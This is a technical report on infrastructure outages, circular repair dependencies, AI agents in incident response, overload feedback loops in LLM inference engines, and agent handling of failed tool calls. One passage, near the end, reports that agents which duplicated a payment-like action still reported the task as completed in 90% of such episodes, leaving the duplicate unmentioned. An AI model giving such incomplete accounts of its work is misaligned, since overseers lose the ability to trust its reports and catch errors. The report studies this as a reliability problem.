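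The control planes of most large clusters went down. Programs that were already running should have carried on, but they used DNS to find each other, and DNS inside the clusters depended on the control plane. This dependency didn't cause failures at first because each node cached recent DNS answers for up to 20 minutes. The rollout to all clusters took only 29 minutes, from 2:51 to 3:20 PM Pacific time, and OpenAI was mainly watching the health of its services, which still looked fine. When the caches expired, the extra DNS queries put even more load on the control planes.

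Alerts fired at 3:13. By 3:16, engineers knew the cause and the first customers were having trouble. But to delete the telemetry service, the engineers had to send a command to the same API servers it was overloading. The trigger was still running, unlike in a metastable failure, and the overload kept engineers from removing it.

OpenAI's engineers simultaneously shrank clusters so that fewer nodes sent requests, blocked network access to the Kubernetes administration API so that new requests could not arrive, and gave the API servers more resources. If the load grew with the square of the cluster's size, halving a cluster would have cut its load to a quarter. OpenAI does not say which measure helped most.

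The first cluster recovered at 4:36, 80 minutes after engineers found the cause. They moved traffic to healthy clusters where they could, but in some other clusters, many programs tried to download what they needed at once and hit resource limits. ChatGPT was fully back at 7:01 and the API at 7:38.

The dependency may have been easy to avoid. Mauskop (2024), in *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, argues that a couple of lines of Kubernetes configuration could have made the outage much less severe. Mauskop writes for Render, a hosting company that runs its own Kubernetes clusters, and assumes that OpenAI's were set up similarly.

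### Facebook, October 4, 2021

Facebook (now Meta) connects its data centers through a private network called the backbone. Facebook (2021) says that during routine maintenance, someone issued a command meant to assess the backbone's capacity, but the command disconnected all the data centers. An audit tool should have stopped the command but had a bug. Communications of the ACM asked Facebook about the tool and got no further details.

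Facebook's DNS servers are in smaller facilities around the world, which advertise their addresses to other networks through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A facility that can't reach the data centers automatically withdraws its advertisements. This works well when one facility has a bad connection, because others can answer in its place. But when the backbone went down, every facility withdrew its advertisements at once, and nobody could reach the DNS servers even though they were still working.

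Phones and computers kept trying to look up Facebook's address. Bill Woodcock of Packet Clearing House, which supports internet infrastructure, told Krebs on Security (2021) that his organization had seen a 40% global increase in stray DNS traffic.

The loss of DNS broke many of the tools that Facebook's engineers normally use to investigate outages. They could not connect to the data centers remotely because both the main network and the out-of-band network, a separate connection meant for such emergencies, were down. Facebook does not explain why the out-of-band network failed. A source quoted in The ISP Column (2021) could not use tools from other companies either.

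Facebook therefore sent engineers to the data centers. Getting in took time, and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access, because Facebook had designed the buildings and equipment to resist intruders. The outage lasted about six hours, according to Snopes' *What Caused the October 2021 Facebook Outage?* (2021).

Power use at individual data centers had dropped by tens of megawatts, and restarting everything at once could have damaged electrical systems or overwhelmed caches. Facebook's engineers had practiced for this in "storm" drills, in which they take a service or a whole region offline. They had never practiced losing the backbone, but they brought the load back gradually without another major failure.

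### What does the repair need?

Engineers can look for this problem in advance by listing everything a repair needs and checking whether any of it could fail in the same event. The list should include the network, DNS, a way to sign in, the repair tools and physical access to the machines.

| Outage | What people needed | Why they could not use it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | The Kubernetes API, to delete the telemetry service | The telemetry service had overloaded it |
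| Facebook, 2021 | Remote access to the data centers | The networks it used were down |
| Facebook, 2021 | Internal tools, to find the fault | Many of them needed Facebook's DNS |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | The customer control panel, to change settings | Signing in required Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for bots, which was down |

Checking the list once may not be enough, because each item has its own dependencies. During Cloudflare's outage on June 12, 2025, all three ways for customers to sign in to the control panel failed. Passwords required Turnstile, Google sign-in required the storage service Workers KV, and company single sign-on required a product called Access. Turnstile also relied on Workers KV, so password and Google sign-in shared a dependency even though they looked separate. The API kept working, so customers who already had API credentials could still get in that way.

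A circular dependency is one in which two systems each need the other to start or recover. Meta (2026) describes one in Twine, the software that starts and manages programs in its data centers. Nothing in a region can start without Twine's control plane, whose services may depend on programs that Twine has to start. The loop rarely matters until a whole region loses power. Meta now runs automated tests for such loops before software changes go live, and has built a recovery kit that can restart Twine's services if a loop gets through.

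Meta also checks its preparations by cutting the power to whole regions without warning the software. It began with regions not yet in use, then moved to small working regions and finally large ones. Meta had found that the signal used to shut down programs after a power loss also stopped parts of Twine, so nothing was left to finish the shutdown. It changed those parts to ignore the signal. So far, these drills have mostly tested storage and databases, and Meta is still working toward running them in regions that serve live user traffic.

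### Emergency access

Engineers call emergency access "break glass". Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) defines it as letting certain people raise their own permissions to make urgent repairs. Cloudflare protects its internal tools with its own security products. During its November and December 2025 outages, those products kept staff from tools they needed, which slowed the repairs. At the time, only a handful of people had emergency access, and it covered few tools. By May 2026, Cloudflare had added backup ways to authorize staff for 18 key services, and more than 200 people had practiced using them in a drill.

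OpenAI's engineers could not get a command through because there were too many other requests, so more permissions would not have helped. If an API server can answer 1,000 requests a second and receives 50,000, a request picked at random has a 2% chance of being answered. Reserving even a small part of the server's capacity for engineers would solve this. OpenAI has promised its engineers access "in any circumstances" but has not said how this will work.

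Attackers could also use any emergency access route. Facebook concluded in its account of the outage that better everyday security is worth a slower recovery from a rare outage. Cloudflare, after two global outages in three weeks, decided to make emergency access more widely available. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice depends partly on how often a company locks itself out.

### Running without the control plane

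Engineers have more time for repairs when a service can keep working after its control plane fails, a property AWS calls static stability. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* gives EC2 as an example. Each physical machine stores the information it needs to route network traffic, so if the control plane fails, the machine gets no updates but its existing connections keep working.

The same idea applies to spare capacity. Suppose the online shop needs 20 servers and spreads them over three zones. If it runs ten in each zone, it can lose a zone and still have 20, but it pays for 50% more servers than it normally needs. A cheaper plan is to launch replacements after a zone fails, but recovery then depends on the control plane. During the October 2025 outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region, customers had trouble launching servers for 14 hours.

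Customers elsewhere may have the same problem, because AWS runs the control planes of many global services from Northern Virginia. Redshift, for example, relied on that region for sign-ins. AWS's *Static stability* recommends keeping control planes out of recovery plans.

OpenAI's DNS caches gave its programs a little static stability, for up to 20 minutes. The company now wants the data plane to survive longer without the control plane. Nodes could, for example, keep using old DNS answers until new ones arrive, though some addresses would gradually become wrong. Longer-lasting caches would also hide a broken control plane for longer, so OpenAI would have to monitor the control plane directly during a rollout, which it has promised to do.

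### When an agent does the repair

Agents are taking on more of this work. Stevens (2026) reports in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* that agents are helping smaller teams find the causes of failures and patch them faster. An agent sent to repair an outage needs everything an engineer's tools need, plus a working model service.

At Anthropic, Claude is the first responder when the systems that build and test software fail. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports that Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. Claude takes instructions through the messaging app Slack, reads its standing instructions from GitHub, and uses its own account to reach Kubernetes and several monitoring services. AWS's October 2025 outage disrupted Slack, among other apps. A company that hosted its shop on AWS and used a similar agent could therefore have lost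 its servers and its means of directing the agent at the same time.

An AWS agent comes even closer to a circular dependency. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how it investigates alarms for Kiro, AWS's coding agent. Somarouthu's team runs the software that carries requests from all Kiro products, including the Kiro command-line tool, to the models. The investigating agent runs on that tool. If the routing software failed completely, the agent that is supposed to diagnose the failure would stop too, unless AWS has given it a separate route to the models.

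The agent can keep working through smaller failures. When one model's answers began stalling at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the agent had a diagnosis ready in under 14 minutes. It can switch models if one fails, but switching doesn't help if the path to all of them fails. The agent has read-only access to AWS accounts and an engineer decides what to do, so losing the agent would slow the diagnosis but would not prevent the engineer from making the repair.

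Outages have already taken AI tools away from engineers. According to Thoughtworks, an outage at Anthropic disrupted both the Claude API and Claude Code on June 2, 2026. Anthropic's own reliability engineers face this problem whenever Claude goes down. One of them, Palcuie, describes in the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?* turning to Claude before the monitoring dashboards since about January 2026. Palcuie's biography for the talk says the job includes having "to fix Claude without Claude when it goes down". None of these accounts shows that losing an agent made an outage last longer, so that risk remains an inference from what happened to other repair tools.

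The shop is more likely to lose its agent during an outage if the same failure can take down both the shop and the agent's model service. Suppose the shop has ten outages a year and the model service is unavailable 1% of the time. If the two fail independently, the shop will be without its agent in about one outage every ten years. If one of the ten outages each year comes from a cloud failure that also takes down the model service, the shop will be without its agent in about one outage every year.

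A second model service helps if it doesn't share the first one's dependencies. CNCF (2026), the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, describes a diagnostic agent that can switch between a commercial model service and a model on the team's own machines by changing a few lines of configuration. The team's own model would be little use as a backup if it ran on the cluster that had failed. A backup may also be less capable, since only one family of models met all the team's requirements.

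Engineers can still work by hand, as they did in both the OpenAI and Facebook outages, but they may get worse at it. Kalache (2026) points out in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems* that engineers learn how a system fails by handling routine incidents. If agents handle those, people will be left with the hardest incidents and less practice. Palcuie shares this worry and gives an example. When a cache in Claude's serving system fails, requests and errors rise together, and Claude keeps concluding that the service needs more servers. Palcuie knows from past outages that the cache is the problem, but says a new team member would probably believe Claude.

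Neither measures how quickly these skills fade. Companies could have engineers handle some routine incidents without an agent, though those repairs would take longer and wake more people at night. Engineers could also practice without the agent in drills, which would not delay repairs for customers.

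## Agents overloading the model services they call

Agents that repair outages need a working model service, which agents can also overload. Three papers from November 2026 tested what happens when a short surge of calls exceeds a service's capacity. In each, the service could stay degraded long after the surge ended, so these were metastable failures. Retries sustained the failure in one paper. In the other two, the service lost the benefit of a cache and could not regain it.

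### The work behind each call

An inference engine, the program that runs a model on graphics processors (GPUs), handles a call in two phases. Prefill processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer, and decode produces the remaining tokens one at a time. An agent's prompts are usually much longer than the model's answers. *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of agents working on command-line tasks, in which the median prompt had 25,600 tokens and the median answer had 160.

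About 98% of those prompt tokens had already appeared in the agent's previous call, so the engine's cache of earlier prompts, called a prefix cache, saves most of the prefill work. In *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, Huang and Liu (2026) found that prefill for a 21,600-token conversation took about 0.15 seconds with the cache and two seconds without it.

### Retries that start too late

In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) ran the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one GPU using vLLM, an open-source engine. The engine could complete 2.78 calls a second. Calls arrived at 0.6 times that rate, except during a 107-second surge when they arrived at 2.7 times that rate. Each prompt had about 12,000 tokens. If an answer took more than two minutes, the client closed the connection and sent the call again within three seconds, up to three times.

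During the 107-second surge, work arrived at 2.7 times the engine's capacity, leaving a backlog of about 182 seconds of work (1.7 × 107). A call at the end of that queue would reach its two-minute timeout before it got an answer. Once arrivals fell to 0.6 times capacity, the spare 0.4 could clear the backlog in about 455 seconds (182 / 0.4), or 7.6 minutes. In runs without retries, service returned to normal eight or nine minutes after the surge, close to this estimate.

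With retries, the client received no answer to any call it first sent in the 12 minutes after the surge. A call that times out four times gives the engine four attempts to process, so calls arriving at 0.6 times capacity became a load of 2.4 times capacity. The engine still completed work at 95–98% of its capacity, but on attempts the client had abandoned. Two other open models, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, failed the same way. Even with retries, all three recovered from a surge at 1.5 times capacity, which left a backlog of only 54 seconds.

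Cancelling abandoned work can shorten recovery from overload, but it may not be enough when clients retry. Zhang and Wang placed a proxy, a program that passes on requests, between the client and vLLM. When the client closed its connection, the proxy closed its connection to vLLM, and vLLM dropped the attempt. Without retries, this cut the first model's recovery time to six minutes. With retries, service did not recover in any run, and the client received answers to only 13–38% of the calls it sent after the surge.

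Detailed records of the Qwen2.5 runs suggest why. About 6.7 attempts reached the engine each second, and most spent nearly all of their two-minute timeout waiting, so the queue held about 800 of them. An attempt that reached the front typically had less than half a second left, but a full answer takes about 4.5 seconds even on a lightly loaded engine. The attempt timed out, vLLM dropped it, and the retry went to the back of the queue. Retries added attempts as fast as cancellation removed them, so the queue stayed the same length. Attempts that vLLM later dropped accounted for 79–85% of the prompt tokens it computed. Roughly 23–55% of those tokens had already been sent to the GPU when the attempt was cancelled, so cancelling saved no work on them.

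Operators might not see this wasted work. vLLM's standard counter includes a prompt only when the first token of the answer appears, so in these runs it missed a third to half of the prompt tokens the engine computed. Software that used this counter to decide when to add servers would have underestimated the load.

### Refusing retries or attaching them

Two methods restored service on all three models. One was a retry budget, under which the proxy refused retries once they exceeded 10% of the first attempts in the past minute. The other was retry coalescing. If a call's earlier attempt was still waiting or running, the proxy attached the retry to it, and the retry received that attempt's answer. The call then created only one piece of work, however often the client resent it, and kept its place in the queue. This made four two-minute waits act like a single wait of about eight minutes.

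The table gives the results for Qwen2.5. Later calls are those the client first sent between 2 and 12 minutes after the surge.

| Treatment of retries | Service recovered | Surge calls answered | Later calls answered within two minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | No | 51–53% | None |
| Retry budget | Yes | 51–54% | 78–82% |
| Retry budget, with cancellation | Yes | 51–53% | 99% |
| Coalescing | Yes | All | 83–90% |
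| Coalescing, with cancellation after ten seconds | Yes | All | 89% |

The budget protected later calls but did almost nothing for those that arrived during the surge. With coalescing, every call got an answer, though nearly half of the surge calls took more than two minutes. Coalescing would therefore be better for an agent that cannot continue its task without an answer, while a budget with cancellation would be better for an application whose users leave after a minute.

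Cancellation can also prevent coalescing. When the proxy cancelled abandoned attempts immediately, the retries had no running attempt to join, and service did not recover. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling solved this. But the retries always arrived within the ten seconds, so the proxy never cancelled anything, and the experiment does not show how well the method cancels work for clients that never retry.

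Coalescing also requires the proxy to recognize when two requests are the same call. OpenAI's Python library, which many programmers use to call models, numbers its retries but does not send an identifier for the call unless the programmer adds one. If a service has several proxies behind a load balancer, a retry must reach the same proxy as the earlier attempt, or the proxies must share their records.

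Shortening the queue by limiting vLLM to 100 attempts also restored service, but only 41% of the surge calls got an answer, compared with 52% with no limit. With the same limit at the proxy and cancellation on, service recovered only if the proxy sent the newest attempts to the engine first. In that case, 93–94% of the surge calls got an answer, though many of the answers were late. This fits the explanation that retries sent in arrival order reach the engine just before they expire.

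### Open sessions that crowd the cache

Lu and colleagues found a failure that can happen without retries. They replayed 216 recorded tasks on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, another open model, using one GPU for prefill and one for decode. A session is an agent's whole conversation with the model during one task. New sessions arrived at 3.3 a minute, and the researchers doubled that rate for ten minutes.

Goodput counts only sessions that finished within four times their duration on an idle engine and whose answers came at an acceptable speed. For sessions that arrived in the hour after the surge, goodput was 17 an hour, compared with 138 in a run without a surge. The engine still completed 80% as many calls as in the run without a surge, but most sessions took too long to count or did not finish. The median wait for the first token rose from 0.2 seconds to about a minute.

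Little's law explains how this loop begins. The average number of open sessions is N = λ × T, where λ is the rate at which sessions arrive and T is their average duration. Each run started with 42 open sessions, which at 3.3 arrivals a minute corresponds to an average duration of about 13 minutes. If slower calls stretch the average to 26 minutes, the number of open sessions rises to about 84, even though agents are arriving at the same rate.

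Every open session needs its conversation in the cache, even while the agent is waiting for a tool. The prefill GPU's cache held 1.09 million tokens. At 26,000 tokens per conversation, 42 sessions just fill it and 84 need twice the space. In the experiments, the share of prompt tokens that the engine found in its cache fell slowly from 95% to 80% as conversations accumulated, then dropped to about 30% when their total size reached roughly twice the cache's capacity.

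The engine had to recompute everything it could not find in the cache. After the surge, this work rose from 2,500 tokens a second to between 28,000 and 35,000, about the most the engine could handle. Calls slowed down, so sessions stayed open longer and their conversations pushed even more of each other out of the cache. A 33% surge did not push the cache past this point, and the engine recovered within 20 minutes.

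To test this explanation, Lu and colleagues ran another experiment in which they added short sessions at four times the normal rate for ten minutes. At the end of the surge, about 110 sessions were open, including 65 of the added ones. In one run, they then ended all the added sessions, and service returned to normal within two minutes. In another, they let the added sessions finish, which took up to 25 more minutes. By then so many ordinary sessions had accumulated that the engine did not recover. The hardware and the arrival of ordinary sessions were the same in both runs, so the leftover sessions must have kept the failure going.

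Common measures of load gave little warning. Before the surge, the engine was using a twelfth of its prefill capacity, and its queues and memory also seemed to have plenty of room. An agent waiting for a tool sends no requests, so a count of requests misses its session even though its conversation needs cache space. A better warning sign is the combined length of all open conversations compared with the size of the cache.

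The researchers built an admission system, BASIN, around this measure. It predicts how long each new conversation will become, reserves that much cache space, and makes new sessions wait when the space runs out. It also uses idle memory on the decode GPUs as extra cache and turns sessions away if demand stays too high. They tested a simpler prototype on four GPUs, using current lengths instead of predictions. After surges at five times the normal rate, the prototype's goodput was 1.2 to 1.7 times that of Continuum, the best existing system they tested, and 2.35 to 3.59 times that of an engine with a cache and no admission control.

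The gain depends on the cache being the bottleneck. On a two-GPU system limited by decode, the prototype achieved 56.7 sessions an hour and Continuum 55.3. The researchers tested the full version of BASIN only in simulation, where it achieved 1.2 to 2.05 times the goodput of the best alternative. Their simulator matched many of the hardware results to within about 12%, but for one competing system it predicted 2.6 times the goodput they had measured.

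### Suspending sessions instead of refusing new ones

Huang and Liu independently found the same loop when they ran the small model Qwen3-8B on a single GPU with the vLLM engine. They ran pairs of 90-minute tests in which both tests received the same sessions at the same times, but one also received about 16 extra sessions over five minutes. In 9 of 12 pairs, the engine collapsed only in the test with extra sessions, and it didn't recover before the test ended. Its throughput was less than half the normal level, and only about 10% of prompt tokens were found in the cache.

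In two other pairs both engines collapsed, so an engine at this load, about 70% of what it could sustain with a working cache, could also fail without an obvious trigger. In a separate test, clearing the cache, as a restart would, made one engine in five collapse with no extra sessions.

The researchers repeated the experiment with the cache turned off and much less traffic. The same burst created a backlog, which the engine either cleared or was still clearing when the test ended. Without a cache, the engine had no cached data to lose, but it could handle less than a quarter as many sessions.

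A collapsed engine is unlikely to recover unless traffic drops sharply. With almost nothing in the cache, each session took about 78 seconds of the engine's time, so the engine could keep up with only about 0.013 new sessions a second. Sessions were arriving at 0.035 a second, so the rate had to fall by almost two thirds before the backlog could shrink. When Huang and Liu lowered the arrival rate after a collapse, the estimated backlog shrank with 0.006 new sessions a second, stayed roughly level with 0.010 and grew with 0.014. Similarly, in a simulation by Lu and colleagues, one system recovered from a large surge when arrivals fell to a fifth of their earlier rate, but not when they fell to two fifths.

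An operator might therefore stop admitting new sessions, but the sessions already open keep making calls and pushing each other's conversations out of the cache. Huang and Liu compared this approach with suspending some of the open sessions. Their software suspends a session by holding its next model call in a queue. The remaining sessions' conversations then fit in the cache, so their calls become fast again. A suspended session usually has to recompute its conversation once when it resumes, but it doesn't lose its work.

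Refusing new sessions restored service in one of seven sets of runs that had collapsed under every method, while suspending sessions restored it in all seven within six minutes. Lu and colleagues' test, in which ending the extra sessions restored service in two minutes, also suggests that reducing the number of active sessions helps a service recover. BASIN lets every admitted session run to completion. When the researchers turned it on in a simulated engine that had already collapsed, it took 103 to 128 minutes to reduce the open and waiting sessions to at most 60. The setups were too different to compare speeds directly, and Huang and Liu's queue also took 10 to 30 minutes to clear after the cache had recovered.

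Huang and Liu's most reliable rule limits the combined length of open conversations. The software admits conversations until they would fill 75% of the cache and suspends some if they exceed 95%. Limiting the number of conversations worked equally well when they were all alike. With a larger model and conversation lengths taken from real coding tasks, a limit on number based on a lighter load failed in all three collapsed runs, while the length rule succeeded in all three.

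Suspension makes agents wait. Sessions that arrived in the 20 minutes after the software began suspending others took a median of 11.6 minutes, compared with 3.8 minutes in runs that never collapsed. If an agent's client times out while its call is on hold, it may send the call again. The two loops could reinforce each other, because a lost cache makes calls slower and slower calls cause more timeouts. None of the three papers tested the loops together. Huang and Liu did not test clients that retry, and conversations did not grow in Zhang and Wang's tests.

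### Looking for the same failure in production

All three papers used open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters and at most four GPUs. Zhang and Wang used random tokens as prompts, Huang and Liu mostly did the same, and Lu and colleagues replayed recorded calls. A large provider can move traffic between many engines and add more, which might stop such a collapse early. But agents in daily use can have longer conversations. Huang and Liu found a median of 136,000 tokens per call in recordings of coding agents, so losing the cache could mean much more recomputation there.

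The surges may also have been unusually large. Lu and colleagues found that traffic in the busiest ten minutes exceeded the hourly average by 16–49% in two sets of records from the cloud company Alibaba. Their two-GPU system recovered from a 33% surge but not from a doubling, although in simulation surges of 25–50% were enough to prevent recovery when the engine was already near its limit. The retry loop also depends on how long clients wait before timing out. Zhang and Wang estimate that with a ten-minute timeout, the loop could start only once the backlog reached about ten minutes.

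The conditions for such a loop exist in production. Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, classified 156 serious incidents on Microsoft's model-serving platform from April to June 2025. About 60% were failures of the inference engine, and about 40% of those (roughly 37 incidents) were timeouts. Zhang and Wang cite this study for cases in which users received timeout errors for calls the engine later finished. But timeouts can have many causes, and these figures do not show how many incidents a feedback loop prolonged.

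The closest public case is an outage of paid ChatGPT plans on February 10, 2026. OpenAI (2026) reports that one group of engines for GPT-5.2 had not regained full capacity after an earlier change, and morning demand exceeded the remaining capacity. Engineers turned on load shedding, disabled some retries "to prevent amplification", and added engines. The disruption lasted about 105 minutes. OpenAI does not mention a prefix cache or say whether retries had already added much load or whether the engines would have recovered without intervention.

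Feedback loops did prolong two other OpenAI outages, but in the software around the models. After a faulty configuration change on February 3, clients retried failed logins, and OpenAI (2026) says the extra traffic slowed recovery in one region. Service returned there two hours later than in most others. On April 20, the system that authorizes ChatGPT requests became overloaded. OpenAI (2026) says the system's "retry, caching, and routing behavior" made the overload worse and prevented a smooth recovery. In another incident, on July 19, OpenAI (2026) lost a copy of an identity database. The failed database requests made caches less effective and increased the load on other services, until protective controls began rejecting requests.

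Other shortages of model capacity ended without any reported loop. On March 4, an automatic system at OpenAI carried out a backlog of changes all at once and took many inference engines out of service. Service recovered after about half an hour as engineers reassigned capacity and the engines returned (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2026) describes 86 minutes of errors on January 21 that ended when the company added capacity.

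None of these reports describes an inference engine that stayed overloaded after demand had returned to a manageable level. To detect this, an outsider would need separate counts of first attempts and retries throughout an outage, and the share of prompt tokens found in the cache. The providers' reports give none of these figures.

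## What agents do when a tool call fails

Ordinary clients, like the one in Zhang and Wang's experiment, retry by a fixed rule. When an agent's tool call fails, the error goes into the prompt as text, and the model can repeat the call, change it, try another tool, or stop and tell the user. For example, it can correct a date after reading in the error message that the date is in the past, which an ordinary client cannot do, but it can also choose a bad response.

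### Retry, fix or stop

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on three kinds of error. A transient error, such as a dropped connection, should soon clear, so the agent should repeat the call. A fixable error identifies a value the agent has to change. After an unrecoverable error, such as a refused permission, the agent should stop and tell the user.

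The first study tested six models on 60 invented scenarios with tools that only read data, such as flight times or orders. It varied how the error reached the model. In the plain form, the error arrived as the tool's output, as it does in most agents. In another form, software removed the failed call and added a note to the user's message. The note described the call and the error and gave advice, for instance that retrying should work. The model no longer had to work out the right step, so scores with the note measure whether it follows advice.

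The table shows how often the models took the correct next step.

| Error | Correct step | Five models, plain | Five models, note | Llama-3.1-8B, plain | Llama-3.1-8B, note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | Repeat the call | 0–37% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Fixable | Correct the call | 2–80% | 98–100% | 98% | 100% |
| Unrecoverable | Stop and tell the user | 100% | 100% | 2% | 0% |

Some models seem to have responded to plain errors in the same way whatever the error was. Qwen3-8B always stopped when it should have, but it never repeated a call after a transient error and corrected only 2% of the fixable ones, so it probably gave up after almost any error. Llama-3.1-8B almost always called again. A fixed rule that retries after a dropped connection and stops after a refusal would have done better than both models on those two kinds of error.

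Whether Llama stopped depended on the layout of the conversation. When the note replaced the failed call, the model kept calling tools in all 60 cases, even when the note included the instruction "Do not call any tool again." When a new user message followed the failed call, it stopped in 59 of 60. A second study therefore kept the failed call and put the note after it. The larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of unrecoverable errors in the plain form, 2% when the note replaced the failed call, and 100% when the note came after it. For the other models, the note's position made almost no difference on average. In recorded coding sessions, a note after the failed call raised the share of correct next steps by 34 percentage points over the plain form, to 56% for one model and 58% for another.

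Writing such a note requires knowing what kind of error occurred. Woo and colleagues built software that guesses this from the error text and tried it on ToolMaze, a benchmark of failing tools from *When Tools Fail* (2026). The software gave the right advice for only 30% of explicit errors and the wrong advice for 4%. The success rate after explicit errors still rose by 14 points with the smaller models and by about 10 with the larger ones.

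### Retrying with the failed attempt still in the prompt

An agent's prompt normally keeps every earlier step, including the failed ones. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) models the case where a failed attempt contaminates the prompt and makes the next attempt more likely to fail. A task has T steps, all of which must succeed. Each step fails with probability e₀ on the first attempt at the task and with a higher probability, e₁, on any later attempt. If the steps fail independently, the first attempt succeeds with probability (1 − e₀)ᵀ and each later one with probability (1 − e₁)ᵀ.

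Suppose, for illustration, that T is 10, e₀ is 5% and e₁ is 10%. The first attempt succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and each retry about 35% of the time (0.90¹⁰). The agent finishes the task within three attempts 83% of the time, compared with 94% if every retry were as likely to succeed as the first attempt.

Yang compares the model with results from Verdent, a coding agent tested on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. Verdent solved 76.1% of them on its first attempt and 81.2% within three, whereas three independent attempts would have solved 98.6%. Yang's model matches the 81.2%, but this is weak evidence for the model because Yang set the success rate of retries (11.3%) to produce that figure. A simpler explanation for the shortfall is that the problems left after a first attempt are the hard ones. Yang also reports that another agent, USEagent, solved 49.5%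 of its tasks within five attempts, when independent attempts would have solved 86.7%. USEagent started each attempt afresh, so contamination cannot explain that gap and may not explain Verdent's either.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured contamination directly in six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. With four calls to choose from, the probability that a model would write a certain faulty call rose from 6% to 54% after that call and its error message appeared in the prompt. Replacing the error message with a neutral reply still produced 83% of the effect, so most of it came from the text of the call itself. Telling the models not to repeat the call did not help.

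Yang advises clearing the failed attempt from the prompt before retrying. In Gumaan's tests, doing so produced 2.6 times as many exact repeats as leaving it in, because the same prompt led the model to the same call. This result depends on the models always choosing the most likely next token. A model that picks tokens partly at random, as most do in daily use, would be more likely to try something else. Replacing the failed call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect and kept the information that is lost when the prompt is cleared.

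Larger models seem to rarely repeat exactly the same call after a failure. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on 24 multi-step tasks and made one tool call fail in each. Depending on the fault, between 12.5% and 22.2% of trials then included at least three calls in a row to the same tool, but at most 1.8% included runs of identical calls. Some of the changed calls may have been sensible corrections, but a loop detector that looks only for identical calls would miss nearly all the runs that were not.

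### When the reply is lost

Suppose the online shop's agent pays a supplier $500. The payment service sends the money, but the network loses its reply and the call times out. The agent would see the same timeout if the request had never arrived. If it retries, the shop may pay twice, and if it gives up, the supplier may get nothing.

The agent can check whether the payment went through before it retries. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana built this check into the software around one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, and tested it on two simulated office tasks (*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, 2026). At the highest fault rate, the check reduced the share of runs with a duplicate action from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other. This comparison overstates the check's benefit, because the prompt told the agent without the check to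 retry without looking first. In a separate test, an agent that checked but never retried caused duplicates in about 20% of runs, compared with 28% for one that checked and then retried if necessary.

Stronger models check whether a failed request took effect before retrying it, even without special software. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) ran nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, through 25,930 episodes with six simulated services. The six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes when the service had done the work and only the reply was missing, but in 56% when the timed-out request was still on its way. In those cases, the agent looked for the result, found nothing and sent the request again before the original arrived.

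Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this problem unless the longest possible delay is known. Until a slow request takes effect, the agent cannot distinguish it from a lost one, so an agent that eventually retries every lost request will also retry one that is merely slow. In a test where late requests took 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking completed every action exactly once in 99% of episodes. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour did so in only 84%.

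An idempotency key is a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out only one request with that label, however many copies arrive, so the agent doesn't need to wait. At first, only two of Li's services accepted keys, and only for some actions. When Li made keys available for every action that needed one, agents used them in 98% of episodes, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The table gives duplicate rates for four models, including one of the weaker ones.

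| What happened to the request | Few actions accept keys | All actions that need keys accept them |
|---|---|---|
| The service completed it, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| The service completed it, but returned an error | 21% | 6% |
| It took effect after the agent had stopped waiting | 61% | 9% |
| The service completed half of a batch, then the call timed out | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

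Among late requests, none of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry. Software around the agent could prevent these duplicates by assigning one key to each intended action.

Li also tested software that retried failed calls up to three times before the model saw any error, as many programming libraries do. The share of episodes with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%, so the agents' own judgment was better than the fixed rule. When the strongest models had no way to check whether an action had gone through, they asked a person in 87% of cases. Their duplicate rate was then 13%, compared with about 30% when they could check for themselves. However, the person was simulated and always knew the right answer.

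The agents' caution also depended on their instructions, which told them to do everything exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so a manager reading the report would have had no reason to look for a second payment.

A key prevents the second payment, but the agent cannot use it to find out whether the first one happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed an agent's software at chosen moments. One version used keys, kept a permanent record of its actions and checked with the target service after each crash. It repeated no actions in 200 trials, while each of three simpler versions repeated 117. With the check switched off, it still repeated none, but in all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, it could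 not determine that the action had succeeded. The full version completed about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also verified permissions and kept tamper-evident records, so keys account for only part of the slowdown.

### Errors that look like answers

A lost reply produces a timeout, but some tools fail by returning a wrong value in the right format, which agents are worse at noticing. In Kraishan's trials, agents treated the result as a problem 91.3% of the time after an explicit error and 58.8% of the time after a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so some of the apparent detections were probably false alarms.

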